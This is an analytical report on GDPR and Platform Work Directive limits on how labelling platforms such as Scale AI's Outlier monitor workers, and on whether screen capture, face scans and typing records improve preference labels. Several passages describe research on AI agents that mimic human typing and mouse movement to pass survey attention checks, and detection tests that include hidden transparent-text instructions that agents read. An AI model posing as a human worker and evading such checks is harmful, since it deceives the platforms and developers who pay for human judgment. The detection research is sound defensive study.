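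Outlier's workers are officially freelancers, so in theory they can take their skills elsewhere, and some can in practice. A doctor who labels answers for $100 an hour on Sunday evenings can refuse a face scan without much hardship. Katya needed the money for rent and could not refuse so easily, so her consent was probably not "freely given" under the GDPR, even if she read every word of the agreement.

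The requirements that consent be specific and informed are also hard to meet. A worker who accepts a set of terms with one click has not consented separately to monitoring, identification and training. To give informed consent, workers must also know who is responsible for using their data and for what purpose. If a developer receives workers' personal data and decides how to use it, a worker who does not know the developer's name cannot give informed consent to that use.

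Consent can still be valid when a worker loses nothing by refusing. TELUS Digital asks for explicit consent when a study needs sensitive details such as health or ethnic origin, and a worker can presumably decline that study and wait for another. The company relies on consent for the AI analysis of its skills interviews "only in jurisdictions where consent is valid for this purpose", which implies that some jurisdictions don't accept it.

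Other companies rely more heavily on consent. TaskVerse's *Privacy Statement* cites informed consent as the basis for collecting details of a worker's browser and device. The language company RWS says in its *Participant Privacy Notice* that it mostly uses consent, given through a Google form, for data that participants supply themselves. Relying on consent is easier to defend for someone who records a few sentences once than for someone who depends on the platform for a living.

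### Legitimate interests, the usual alternative

Companies that cannot obtain valid consent often rely on "legitimate interests" instead. This basis does not require the person's agreement. It has three conditions, which the EDPB (2026), the body that brings together Europe's data protection authorities, restates in guidelines on collecting web pages for AI training:

1. The company, or somebody else, has a legitimate interest.
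2. The company needs to process the personal data to pursue it.
3. The person's interests and rights do not outweigh it.

Outlier's screen captures probably pass the first condition, since a company may want to avoid paying for hours that nobody worked. The second is harder to meet, because a tool that captured only the task window might detect most false hours without photographing a worker's messages. The third depends partly on what workers reasonably expect and on how much harm the captures could do. A worker paid by the hour may expect some check on her time, but she probably doesn't expect the company to capture a message from her doctor.

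A worker can object to a company's use of her data if the company never relied on her consent, though she then has no consent to withdraw. The company must stop unless it has compelling reasons that override her interests or needs the data for a legal claim. This right is strong in principle, but it does not oblige the platform to offer her another project after she objects.

### noyb's three grievances

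noyb represents the five workers under a provision of the GDPR that lets non-profit groups bring complaints for individuals. Normally, one national authority leads the investigation of a company that operates across the EU. Scale AI has no main establishment there, so each worker complained in their own country, as Rijo explains. Four authorities may now examine similar facts and reach different conclusions. noyb wants them to consider fines, which for serious breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It also wants them to look into how Outlier assigns tasks, according to Bot Mutiny.

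A separate EU rule requires websites to get consent before they use trackers or otherwise store or read information on someone's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the person has asked for. Legitimate interests cannot replace that consent. A worker does not need a LinkedIn or TikTok tracker to compare two answers, so legality depends on whether Outlier asked for permission and whether a worker who refused could carry on working. If both are true, Scale AI's public claim that workers consented is plausible for the trackers. If the trackers ran regardless of consent, the company has little legal defence.

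noyb's lawyer Lisa Steinfeld Leiser said that such tracking "really goes against all reasonable expectations". This phrase has legal weight, because people's reasonable expectations count when a regulator balances their interests against a company's.

In its September 2025 policy, Scale AI bases identity verification, which includes measuring workers' faces, on its legitimate interest in reducing fraud. That might be enough for ordinary data. But the GDPR generally forbids companies to process biometric data to identify someone uniquely, and the exceptions include explicit consent but not legitimate interests. Scale AI therefore has to show that workers gave explicit consent somewhere, perhaps on a screen during the check, or that another exception applies. Scale AI acknowledges in the policy that some laws may treat the face measurements as biometric or sensitive.

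Any such consent would also have to be freely given, and Scale AI offers an alternative to the face scan only in some circumstances. If every worker could choose another option, such as a video call with a member of staff, consent to the face scan would be far more convincing. Based on the published documents, the face checks look like a harder problem for the company than the screen captures.

The law could become more lenient under the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Wolters Kluwer's *Everywhere at Once*, a commentary on the package's effects at work, explains that the package would permit biometric identity checks if only the person being checked controls the biometric data or the means of checking them, as when a phone recognises its owner's face without sending the measurements anywhere. Outlier's checks would not obviously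 qualify, because Scale AI can store the measurements itself. The commentary objects that giving workers this control does not solve the main problem, which is that a person who needs the job cannot refuse the check.

A company must normally answer a request for a copy of personal data within a month, and can take two more months if the request is complex. The four workers say Scale AI did not answer their requests, and even the most recent was almost five months old when noyb filed its complaints. If they are right and Scale AI had no special reason to refuse, this is the simplest breach to prove.

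### Does Scale AI contradict itself?

Scale AI told Reuters that its practices are disclosed and require workers' consent. But according to Popular AI, the company states in its screen-monitoring notice that its legal basis under the GDPR is legitimate interests, not consent. When a worker selects a window to share, the browser gets technical permission to capture it, but Scale AI does not treat this as legal consent.

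Both statements can be true, because "consent" in the press apparently means that workers know about a practice and have agreed to it, while in the notice it means a specific legal basis with strict conditions. A company can ask workers to press a button to agree and still rely on a different legal basis to process their data.

The press statement does not strengthen Scale AI's legal position, though. Under legitimate interests, the company has to show that the captures are necessary and proportionate, and a worker's click does not prove either. If it relied on consent, it would have to show that workers could refuse without losing out, which would be difficult because refusing excludes them from monitored projects.

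Scale AI's 2025 policy lists 14 purposes for which the company uses workers' information, and none rests on consent. Nine rest on legitimate interests alone, and the other five on a contract, a legal obligation or a mixture of bases. The policy nevertheless states that workers can withdraw any consent they have given. Consent may play some role in Outlier's newer policy, published in March 2026, or in a separate document that covers cookies.

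Scale AI told journalists that its practices require workers' consent, but for most purposes workers have no right to withdraw it. A worker who reads the statement could conclude that she has this right. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the EDPB called it fundamentally unfair to tell people that a company relies on their consent when it actually relies on something else. Scale AI may not have breached these guidelines, because it made the statement to journalists and its notice to workers is accurate on this point. But the statement misleads the public about how much choice workers have.

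### What the Platform Work Directive forbids

The EU's Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) has since set rules specifically for digital platforms. It applies to platform work that people do in the EU, online or in person, wherever the company has its headquarters. To be covered, a platform must organise the work at a customer's request and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. Outlier appears to fit this definition.

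Some of the directive's protections are only for employees, and it makes it easier for workers to prove that they are employees. Its main rules on personal data also cover the genuinely self-employed. A platform may not use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to:

- process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state;
- process data about private conversations, including those with other workers or their representatives;
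- collect data while the worker is neither working nor offering to work;
- predict whether workers will exercise fundamental rights, such as joining a union;
- infer ethnic origin, migration status, political opinions, religion, disability, health, union membership or sexual orientation;
- identify a worker by comparing biometric data with a database of other people's.

Several of these rules affect preference labelling. A platform whose software inferred a worker's politics from her choices between answers would break the fifth rule, even if she had consented. Screen monitoring could break the second rule when an automated tool captures and analyses a private message. Since Outlier's captures can include such messages, Scale AI would have to change the tool or show that it does not process them.

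The last prohibition covers only searches for an unknown face among many. Under the directive's preamble, a platform may still compare a worker's face with data the same worker supplied earlier, if the GDPR allows it. Checks like Persona's appear to be comparisons of this kind, so the directive does not ban them outright.

The preamble also states that platforms should not process workers' personal data on the basis of consent, because platform workers often have no real choice. A preamble guides how courts read a directive but creates no obligations of its own. Even so, this one weakens the legal position of companies such as RWS and TaskVerse, which name consent as their basis for processing data, more than that of Scale AI, which mostly does not.

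The directive could also affect the suspensions and withheld pay that can follow an automated check of Outlier's screen captures. Under the directive, software could still flag a suspicious capture, but a human must decide whether to suspend or close an account, and the platform must explain in writing why it has suspended a worker or refused to pay. By contrast, Wolters Kluwer expects the Digital Omnibus to make fully automated decisions easier to justify under the GDPR.

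Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive does not by itself impose duties on a private company, so where a country has missed the deadline, a worker cannot sue a platform for breaking the directive. Courts must still interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. The GDPR, by contrast, applies directly in every member state.

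Workers in Kenya or Colombia have no such directive. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, has been negotiating a global standard for platform work. In June 2025 its annual conference decided that the standard should be a convention, which binds only the countries that ratify it, together with a non-binding recommendation, and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. Ratification can take years, so even a successful vote would give workers no immediate rights against a platform.

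### Is a label the worker's personal data?

All of these data rights apply only to personal data. A name or a face scan is plainly personal data, but a preference label looks more like a fact about two chatbot answers.

The closest precedent is *Nowak*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2017 (C-434/16). Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an exam and asked for a copy of his script. The Irish data protection authority refused to treat the script as his personal data. The court disagreed, holding that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. Nowak's answers met all three tests because they reflected his knowledge and judgment, the examiners used them to assess him, and the result could affect his career.

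Many labels pass the same tests. A label's content relates to the worker because it records what she judged to be better. If the platform checks the label against a gold question, a task whose answer it has fixed in advance, it also uses the label to assess her, and the result can affect her pay or her access to projects. A label that nobody checks has a weaker link to her by purpose and effect, but its content still relates to her.

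The examiner in *Nowak* had a job that resembles a labelling worker's even more closely. The court held that the examiner's comments were Nowak's personal data because they assessed him, and accepted that they were the examiner's personal data too. A worker who writes "B is better because it mentions the rent" is in much the same position, except that the worker is assessing a chatbot, which has no data rights.

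In a 2025 judgment, *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P), the court held more directly that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. The case concerned comments that an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, had collected from people affected by the failure of a Spanish bank. The agency replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. But the court also held that coded comments are not automatically personal data for a recipient with no realistic means of finding out who wrote them.

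The arrangement between a platform and a developer is very similar. The labels are almost certainly personal data for the platform, which can link worker IDs to people, but may not be for a developer who receives only labels and IDs. They are personal data for the developer too if it also receives names or résumés, as Scale AI's policy allows, or can recognise workers from what they write.

The Digital Omnibus would write a version of this distinction into the GDPR. Information would not be personal for a company that cannot identify the person, even if another company can. Wolters Kluwer fears that AI companies could then train on workers' data without having to meet the GDPR's duties. Critics say the proposal goes some way beyond the 2025 judgment, but a developer that receives only codes can already argue that the GDPR does not cover the labels.

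If the labels are personal data, a worker can ask the platform for a copy of them, although it may withhold parts that would reveal trade secrets. She may also be able to find out who the secret client is. In a 2023 case about the Austrian postal service (C-154/21), the Court of Justice ruled that people who ask who received their data are generally entitled to the recipients' names, not just categories such as "AI developers". A platform could argue that the data it sent was not personal data for the client, and the courts have not yet settled how the two rulings apply together to preference labels.

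Under *Nowak*, an exam candidate cannot use the right to correct data to replace a wrong answer, because the script accurately records what he wrote at the time. By the same reasoning, a worker could correct a label that the platform had attributed to the wrong person, but not one she now regrets.

### What withdrawal can mean after training

A worker who withdraws consent to the use of her labels could be asking for any of four things. The platform can delete the key that links the labels to her name, or it can remove the labels from the dataset. The developer can retrain the reward model without them, and it can then retrain the language model. Each step takes more work than the last, and the final one could mean repeating a large part of the language model's training to remove one person's influence.

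The GDPR does not clearly require the expensive steps. Withdrawing consent stops future use of the data but does not make earlier use unlawful. The company must also delete the data if it has no other legal basis for keeping them. If the company relied on a contract or a legitimate interest instead of consent, the worker has no consent to withdraw and has to object or argue that the company no longer needs the data. TELUS Digital tells workers that even if they withdraw from a study, it will keep their work until the study ends because of its obligations to its customer.

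One person's withdrawal would change little in a dataset such as HelpSteer3, which kept the three labels that agreed most for each of 40,476 comparisons, or about 121,000 labels. Spread evenly over 6,400 workers, that is about 19 each, or 0.016% of the total. Removing one worker's 19 labels would have almost no visible effect on a reward model. The worker therefore has less practical reason to insist on retraining, and the developer has less reason to keep her labels in the next version.

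A worker's withdrawal can change an individual comparison, however. NVIDIA's researchers averaged the three scores and rounded the result. Suppose two workers score a pair +1, meaning that the second answer is slightly better, and a third scores it −1, meaning that the first is. The average is 0.33, which rounds to a tie, and the researchers did not train reward models on ties. If the third worker withdraws, the average becomes +1, and the pair could enter training as a preference for the second answer, even though she preferred the first.

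Publication makes withdrawal even harder. NVIDIA could remove a worker's labels from its own copy of HelpSteer3, but not from copies that others have already downloaded. Deleting names early protects workers against some of these risks, but a worker can't have her labels removed once nobody can tell which ones are hers.

A platform could make a more modest promise it can keep, by telling workers before they start that they may withdraw their labels until a stated date, when training or publication begins, and what will still be possible afterwards. A worker could then decide whether to take the job knowing that her judgments will stay in the model after that date.

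## What is monitoring for, and does it improve labels?

EU law lets a platform monitor workers for its legitimate interests only if it needs the data. Whether Outlier needs screenshots, face scans and typing records depends on what would go wrong without them, and on whether simpler checks would work as well.

### The platforms' case

A company that buys preference labels cannot tell good from bad by looking at them, because a surprising label may be an honest disagreement rather than a mistake. Liu and colleagues add that the developer mixes each worker's labels with those of many others, and often with labels from AI models, so it cannot trace a chatbot's poor performance to a worker who skipped the reading. Unless somebody checks, a worker who picks at random earns as much as one who spends twenty minutes on the task.

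Careless workers also hurt careful ones. When workers compete for tasks, as they do on Outlier, those who don't read the answers finish sooner and can claim more of the work. Customers who cannot tell careful work from careless work will eventually pay less for both.

Platforms also sell the judgment of particular people. A developer that pays for a doctor's opinion of a medical answer gains little if a stranger is using the doctor's account. If the worker pastes the question into ChatGPT, the developer has paid human rates for an opinion it could have bought from a chatbot for a few cents. A platform cannot tell its customers how often either happens unless it checks.

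### The trade in verified accounts

Outlier pays people according to where they live, so an account registered in Canada or Spain is worth more than one registered in Kenya or India. AlgorithmWatch found people trading such accounts in Facebook and WhatsApp groups, one of which had about 1,000 members. Accounts on other platforms, including Prolific and CrowdGen, were also on offer. A typical arrangement has three steps:

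1. A resident of a high-paying country supplies an identity document, an address and a phone number, and passes the platform's check.
2. Someone elsewhere logs in through a residential proxy, a service that makes internet traffic appear to come from a home in that country.
3. That person does the tasks, and the two split the pay.

One Kenyan worker said the owner of his Canadian account let him keep 50%. Another man, who wanted to open an account with a Spanish resident's papers, said he prepared ten false accounts a day for work. These figures come from people with something to sell, and at least one seller was a swindler. That seller took $70 from AlgorithmWatch's reporter, demanded and got another $30, then asked for $50 more and never handed over an account.

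People traded worker accounts before there were chatbots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how the researcher Leib Litman found Facebook posts offering worker IDs for Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. Some responses that looked automated came from people in other countries who spoke little English.

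An identity check at sign-up does not stop this trade, because the sellers advertise verified accounts. The check confirms that a real Canadian opened the account, but not who is using it today. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it also relies on "real-time behavioral signals". One man who said he managed a team in Kenya complained that the company had blocked 40 of his accounts. He was sure his proxies had not given him away and could not work out what had. If his story is true, monitoring caught people using accounts that had passed the identity check.

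The effect on labels depends on the project. The Kenyan worker with the Canadian account said he was experienced in mathematics, chemistry and biology, and he may judge a proof as well as any Canadian. But if a developer wants to know what Canadians consider polite, his honest opinion will go into the data under the wrong nationality. The account's quality score is also misleading, because the owner can pass the account to somebody less able.

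### How often do workers use chatbots?

In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid MTurk workers to summarise research abstracts. From the workers' keystrokes and the style of their summaries, the researchers estimated that 33–46% had used a language model.

In a second study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) moved the task to Prolific, where researchers recruit people for surveys and experiments. They trained a classifier on summaries people had written before chatbots became common and on summaries generated by ChatGPT and GPT-4. Using the classifier, they estimated that about a third of the 168 summaries collected on Prolific were AI-written.

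They then tried to reduce the share of AI-written summaries. They randomly assigned 720 people to nine groups, one for each combination of three kinds of request and three kinds of hurdle. The table gives the estimated share in each group.

| Request | No hurdle | Text shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Hint to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
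| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct request with a hurdle cut chatbot use by more than 40% but did not improve the summaries. Summaries that the classifier attributed to AI kept more of the abstracts' essential terms than the human ones, though they resembled each other more. Among summaries that people apparently wrote themselves, the direct request reduced the share of essential terms. Preventing chatbot use therefore makes more sense when a developer wants human judgment for its own sake, as with preference labels, than when it only wants a good summary.

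Summarising medical abstracts is tedious for people and easy for chatbots, so these figures are a poor guide to other work. The best current evidence comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which observed chatbot use directly by matching the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. All the workers used ChatGPT at least weekly. Although 68% of them had used it on at least one study, they used it in only 1% of submissions, and that rate did not detectably rise over the three years.

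Twenty-one workers, about 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the submissions affected by chatbot use. Without them, the rate would have been 0.4%. This supports the platforms' case for tracking individual workers over time, since removing a small number of people could prevent most of the chatbot use.

The findings also bear on preference labelling, because the chatbot supplied a subjective answer, such as an attitude, preference or evaluation, in 55% of the affected submissions, and about half involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Prolific's optional chatbot detector screens only written responses, so it does not cover those three formats. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of affected submissions, including all 60 where the instructions clearly prohibited AI and a payment decision was on record.

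The 1% figure may be too low for labelling platforms. Most of the workers also used other AI services, whose histories Sehgal and colleagues did not collect. Chatbot use was also more common on longer and better-paid tasks, and expert labelling is usually both. But the figure could also be too high, because the sample contained only regular ChatGPT users, who probably use it for paid tasks more than the average worker does.

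Rates of chatbot use also differ widely between platforms. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and MTurk, for the same pay. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk as likely chatbot users, based on copying and pasting and on people's admissions. An AI developer would therefore learn little from an average for online workers and would need a measurement from the platform it uses.

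If a chatbot leans towards long or agreeable answers, every worker who consults it adds the same bias to the labels, much as conforming workers do, whereas random labels add no shared bias. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected chatbot users gave significantly different answers to six of the nine opinion questions. Some may have clicked carelessly rather than used a chatbot, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

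### Can an AI agent do the whole job?

An AI agent can operate a browser and complete a task without help from the account's owner. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent built to answer surveys. It had an invented age, education and income, and it stored its earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It paused for as long as a person would need to read, moved the mouse, and typed one key at a time, with typos. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which are questions with an obvious answer that catch people who aren't reading.

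Westwood showed that such an agent was possible, but he did not show that many people were using one. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that he had overstated the threat and confused several different risks. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so the company has an interest in their conclusion. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that found few agents and had similar ties to Prolific. Natalia Pinzón, an outside researcher, called that study rigorous but said the problem also includes coordinated fraud by people.

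Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to a range of AI agents, and kept the five that caught agents without failing many people. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of the five, while every commercial agent with simple instructions failed at least one. The researchers then ran the survey on seven online platforms, where failure rates ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on MTurk. Some of those who failed were probably people who had pasted in answers.

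The most effective test checked the typing for signs such as an unnaturally even rhythm or too few keystrokes for the length of the answer. Another placed instructions on the page in transparent text, which an agent reads but a person cannot see. Neither test requires the worker's name.

One agent evaded every test, but its designer knew the tests and could practise on them. The agent took 22.5 minutes to finish a survey that took people about eight, and each run cost $6.23 when the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues take some comfort from this, but the cost would offer much less protection on a labelling platform, where 22.5 minutes of work at $100 an hour would earn $37.50.

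### Gold questions

Gold questions are the traditional way to catch careless workers. In preference labelling, a platform might pair a correct answer with one that gets a basic fact wrong, and mix this pair in with the real tasks.

Suppose a worker must get at least 8 of 10 gold questions right. If p is the chance of getting each one right, then

P(pass) = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

The numbers 45, 10 and 1 count the ways to get exactly eight, nine or ten right. A worker who guesses has p = 0.5 and passes 5.5% of the time. A worker who is right 90% of the time passes 93% of the time. A longer test with the same 80% pass mark separates them better:

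| Pass mark | Guesser passes | 90%-accurate worker passes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 5.5% | 93.0% |
| 16 of 20 | 0.6% | 95.7% |

These odds look good for a single test, but a platform can easily misuse the results. Suppose 900 of its 1,000 workers are 90% accurate and 100 are guessing. On the ten-question test, about 95 guessers and 63 good workers fail, so 40% of those who fail are good workers. If the platform repeats the test every week and dismisses anyone who fails once, fewer than half of the good workers will be left after ten weeks. The platform would do better to combine results over time, or to treat one failure as a reason to look more closely.

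A guesser who opens ten accounts has a 43% chance of passing with at least one. Gold questions therefore work much better if the platform can limit how many accounts each person opens, which is one of the better arguments for checking identity.

Chatbots weaken gold questions further, because a question with a clear right answer is usually easy for a language model. These questions still catch some chatbot users. Xu and Malkin included a reading-comprehension question that the leading chatbots could answer, but only 67% of suspected chatbot users got it right, compared with 91% of everyone else. The researchers suspect these people used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest without reading. Gold questions are also less reliable in preference labelling, where a careful worker may honestly disagree with the platform's answer.

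### Time limits and consistency warnings

A platform can set a maximum time for a task, a minimum time, or both. The maximum controls how much it pays, and the minimum catches people who finish too quickly to have read the answers. Neither limit helps much in detecting chatbot use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers online. Of the 44 who had noticed workers using chatbots, 28 had treated unusually fast work as a sign of it. But the workers Xu and Malkin suspected of using chatbots took a median of about ten minutes, against six for everyone else, though that difference could be due to chance.

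The way a platform pays workers can undermine its time checks. A bonus for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, like the one Outlier reportedly offered, rewards workers for hurrying, even though a minimum time is meant to slow them down.

Consistency warnings let workers correct a mistake before they submit it. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) used them to collect preference labels from 599 workers on Prolific. Each worker compared two messages that an AI assistant might send on somebody's behalf, marked whether either one revealed private information or left out something useful, and chose the better message. She had to explain her choice in at least 12 words. The interface displayed a warning if she marked only one message as revealing private information and then chose it, or if she tried to save her answer in less than 90 seconds.

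Workers who saw these warnings could correct a box they had ticked by mistake, or dismiss the warning and keep their answer if they thought the leak was trivial. This makes a warning much less likely to distort honest labels than a rule that rejects the answer automatically.

Tamber and colleagues used tougher checks as well. They admitted only workers with at least 200 earlier submissions and a 99% approval rate. A language model assessed every explanation, and the researchers reviewed workers whose explanations it often flagged. If they confirmed that a worker had done poor work, they removed all of that worker's labels. In the final dataset, pairs of workers agreed on the better message 78% of the time. It is impossible to tell how much the warnings contributed to that figure. The researchers developed the interface through three trials with five workers each, enough to find confusing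 instructions but too few to measure an effect on quality.

### What clicks and typing reveal

In 2011, Jeffrey Rzeszotarski and Aniket Kittur proposed judging online workers by how they worked as well as what they submitted. They recorded behaviour such as clicks, scrolling and pauses, and reported that models trained on these records could predict the quality of work in classification, writing and comprehension tasks. Session replay at Outlier records the same kinds of behaviour in far more detail.

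Xu and Malkin's results suggest that much of this detail is useless for spotting chatbot use. Suspected users averaged 72 mouse clicks, and other people averaged 69. Frequent switching to another browser tab identified suspected users with 80% accuracy, but classifying everyone as a non-suspect would have been 77% accurate, because only 46 of the 199 people in that analysis were suspects.

Copying and pasting was more informative. Xu and Malkin flagged people who copied at least ten words from the survey and pasted at least ten from somewhere else, or who pasted something for every written question. These rules, together with people's own admissions, covered every response the researchers suspected after reading all the data by hand. But Xu and Malkin devised the rules from those same responses and had no independent record of who had used a chatbot, so the error rate is unknown.

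A looser rule would flag many innocent people. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with a written question. Some of them may only have been looking up a word or moving their own text.

The more successful tests rely on typing and pasting, and preference labelling often involves neither. A worker can photograph two answers with her phone, ask a chatbot which is better, and click on its choice. The browser records an ordinary click, and a screenshot of her computer shows only the task. If she also has to explain her choice, she may be caught pasting the chatbot's explanation, but she could retype it instead. Xu and Malkin recommend screen recording only as a last resort, because it invades people's privacy and still doesn't catch everyone.

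Workers wrongly suspected of using a chatbot can lose pay. Of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen chatbot use, 17 rejected the submissions, 17 blocked the workers and seven withheld payment. The most common signs they relied on were fast completion and a writing style that seemed AI-generated, so a fluent writer who works quickly could be wrongly suspected.

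None of these studies compared preference labels from monitored workers with labels from similar unmonitored workers. They support using a few specific signals to find suspicious work, but they do not establish that recording a whole work session improves preference labels. A worker's conduct may also change when she knows somebody is watching.

### How much checking does a company need?

Liu and colleagues treat this as a principal–agent problem, in which a principal (here, the company) pays an agent (the worker) for effort it cannot see. The worker chooses η, the share of her labels to which she gives full attention. If she is paid w, her benefit is G(w) − E(η), where G(w) is what the money is worth to her and E(η) is the burden of the effort. The company's benefit is μ(η) − w, the value of the labels minus her pay.

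The company sees only the results of n checks, not η itself, and it announces in advance how pay will depend on those results. The worker then chooses the level of attention that suits her best. The company has to find checks and a pay rule that make careful work worthwhile for her.

The obvious check is to have an expert label the same pair and see whether the two agree. If a share p of attentive workers prefers answer A, and the expert prefers it with probability q, then

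P(worker and expert agree) = ½ + 2η(p − ½)(q − ½)

Comparing a worker's labels with an expert's works badly for close calls. If p and q are both 0.6, a fully attentive worker agrees with the expert 52% of the time, and one who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time. On such pairs, a company would have to check almost 7,000 labels to tell the two workers apart with a 5% risk of error either way. If p and q are both 0.9, the attentive worker agrees 82% of the time, and about 20 labels are enough.

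Real datasets contain both kinds of pair. In three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even an ideal test would need 100 to 500 labels to judge one worker reasonably well. If a worker produces 1,000 labels a week, a company that wants weekly assessments might do better to give the work to the experts.

Liu and colleagues propose showing workers some pairs twice instead. If δ measures how unsteady an attentive worker's choices are, then

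P(both labels match) = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ at 0.02, a fully attentive worker repeats her first choice 99% of the time, one who pays attention to 80% of the pairs does so 89% of the time, and one who flips a coin does so 50% of the time. The check needs no expert and does not penalise a worker for holding an unusual opinion. But δ is probably higher for close calls, where the method is supposed to help most. The check also measures only consistency, which is just part of honesty. A worker who always picks the longer answer would get a perfect score, as would one who remembers her first choice or always chooses what she thinks the reviewer wants.

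The value of extra checks also depends on the pay rule. A company can offer a fixed bonus to workers who pass enough checks, or it can raise pay in proportion to the share of checks they pass. Liu and colleagues compare each rule with an ideal in which the company sees η directly. With proportional pay, the company's loss relative to that ideal shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of checks, so four times as many checks cut the loss to a quarter. With a bonus, it shrinks as 1/√(n log n), and the same increase cuts it only to a little under half.

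The loss arises because workers dislike risk. Even a careful worker can fail a check by bad luck, and someone who needs the money for rent will want higher pay to accept that risk. But if a worker cares only about her average pay, proportional pay reaches the ideal with any number of checks.

This theory of attention has not been tested in an experiment on workers. It leaves out conformity, so it cannot show whether paying workers to agree with an expert would lead them to predict the expert's choice. It does imply that a company can reward careful work by checking a modest sample of labels, without recording everything the worker does.

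### Which checks need to know who the worker is?

| What the platform needs | Checks and tasks |
|---|---|
| No lasting identifier | Minimum explanation length; contradiction and speed warnings; blocking or detecting pasted text; tests for AI agents |
| A stable worker ID | Gold-question scores over time; repeated pairs; pay based on quality; approval history; finding people who repeatedly use chatbots |
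| A legal identity | Tax records and many forms of payment; confirming a professional licence |

Checks in the first row examine one submission at a time. A platform can reject a pasted explanation without knowing whether the same person pasted one yesterday. Checks in the second row combine many submissions, so they need a code that links them, but the code can be a random number. Measuring the quality of a doctor's labels is a check of this second kind, but verifying that she is a doctor falls in the third row.

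Limiting each person to one account is harder to classify. The platform must recognise anyone who signs up twice, usually by checking identity documents. Some evidence suggests that strict enrolment helps. Zhang and colleagues found that the platforms with low failure rates had sign-up procedures that seemed to prevent anyone from running many agents at once. Prolific, which had the lowest rate, advertises that it checks participants' identity documents. But platforms differ in many other ways, and the sellers AlgorithmWatch found were also offering Prolific accounts.

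To catch a worker who hands her account to somebody else, a platform needs to know whether the same person is still using it. It can compare a new picture of the user's face with an earlier one without knowing the worker's name, although a face scan is sensitive and can identify her.

In Sehgal and colleagues' study, 21 workers accounted for most of the chatbot use. A platform could use worker IDs alone to find such people and stop giving them work. It would need to know more about them only to stop them from coming back under new accounts.

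## Are people more candid when they cannot be identified?

A worker ID helps a platform find careless workers, but a worker who knows her labels can be traced to her may be less willing to give an unpopular opinion. Most research on this comes from questionnaires that ask people about drugs, sex or crime under more and less private conditions. Workers who give preference labels compare two answers rather than report their own behavior, so these findings apply best when the choice would reveal something about the worker.

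### Admissions on paper and on screen

*Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes* (Gnambs and Kaspar, 2014) combined results from 39 articles that compared answers to the same sensitive questions on paper and on a computer. The 48 samples included more than 125,000 people, most of them young. Answering on a computer raised the odds that someone admitted to a behavior by 19%. If 10% of people admitted to it on paper, about 12% would admit to it on a computer.

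The increase was 29% for sexual behaviour and 17% for drink, tobacco and drugs. The increases for crime (14%) and for abuse or suicide attempts (7%) could have been due to chance. The computer made more difference for cocaine or heroin than for smoking, and more difference when people were alone. In the American samples, the researchers' model estimated the increase at 61% for people who answered alone and 18% for people with others nearby.

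All of these surveys were anonymous, because Gnambs and Kaspar left out any that could identify the people who answered. Their results therefore show the effect of people feeling they have more privacy, not the effect of a researcher removing their names. Gnambs and Kaspar distinguish anonymity, which means that nobody can link an answer to a person, from privacy, which means that nobody else is expected to see the answer. A platform could give a developer codes instead of workers' names and still leave the workers feeling watched, because session replay shows the platform's staff what the workers typed.

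Gnambs and Kaspar also cite an experiment by Lucas and colleagues (2014) in which people's answers depended on whether they believed a person was observing them, not on whether a person actually was. If that holds for labelling, a privacy protection will make workers more candid only when they know about it and trust it.

Two other meta-analyses found almost no difference between paper and computer. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires* reports an overall effect of 0.01 across measures of socially desirable answering, personality and mental illness. *Social desirability is the same in offline, online, and paper surveys* combined 51 studies with 16,700 participants. Privacy seems to matter when a person has something specific to hide, which would reconcile these results with the larger effects for sex and drugs. Questionnaires on socially desirable answering mostly measure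 how far people flatter themselves in general, while Gnambs and Kaspar counted admissions of particular acts that could get somebody into trouble.

Privacy does not remove all reluctance, though. Coffman, Coffman and Ericson found in *Size of LGBT Population and Magnitude of Anti-Gay Sentiment* that people under-reported both LGBT identity and hostility to gay people even when they answered anonymously and in private. A developer that wants workers' honest views on such subjects can't assume deleting names will be enough.

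### More admissions, less care

A rise in admissions can come from careless answers, though researchers often treat it as a rise in honesty. Suppose 2% of people have used heroin, and 5% of those surveyed tick yes or no at random. If everyone else answers truthfully, 4.4% will appear to have used it, more than twice the true figure.

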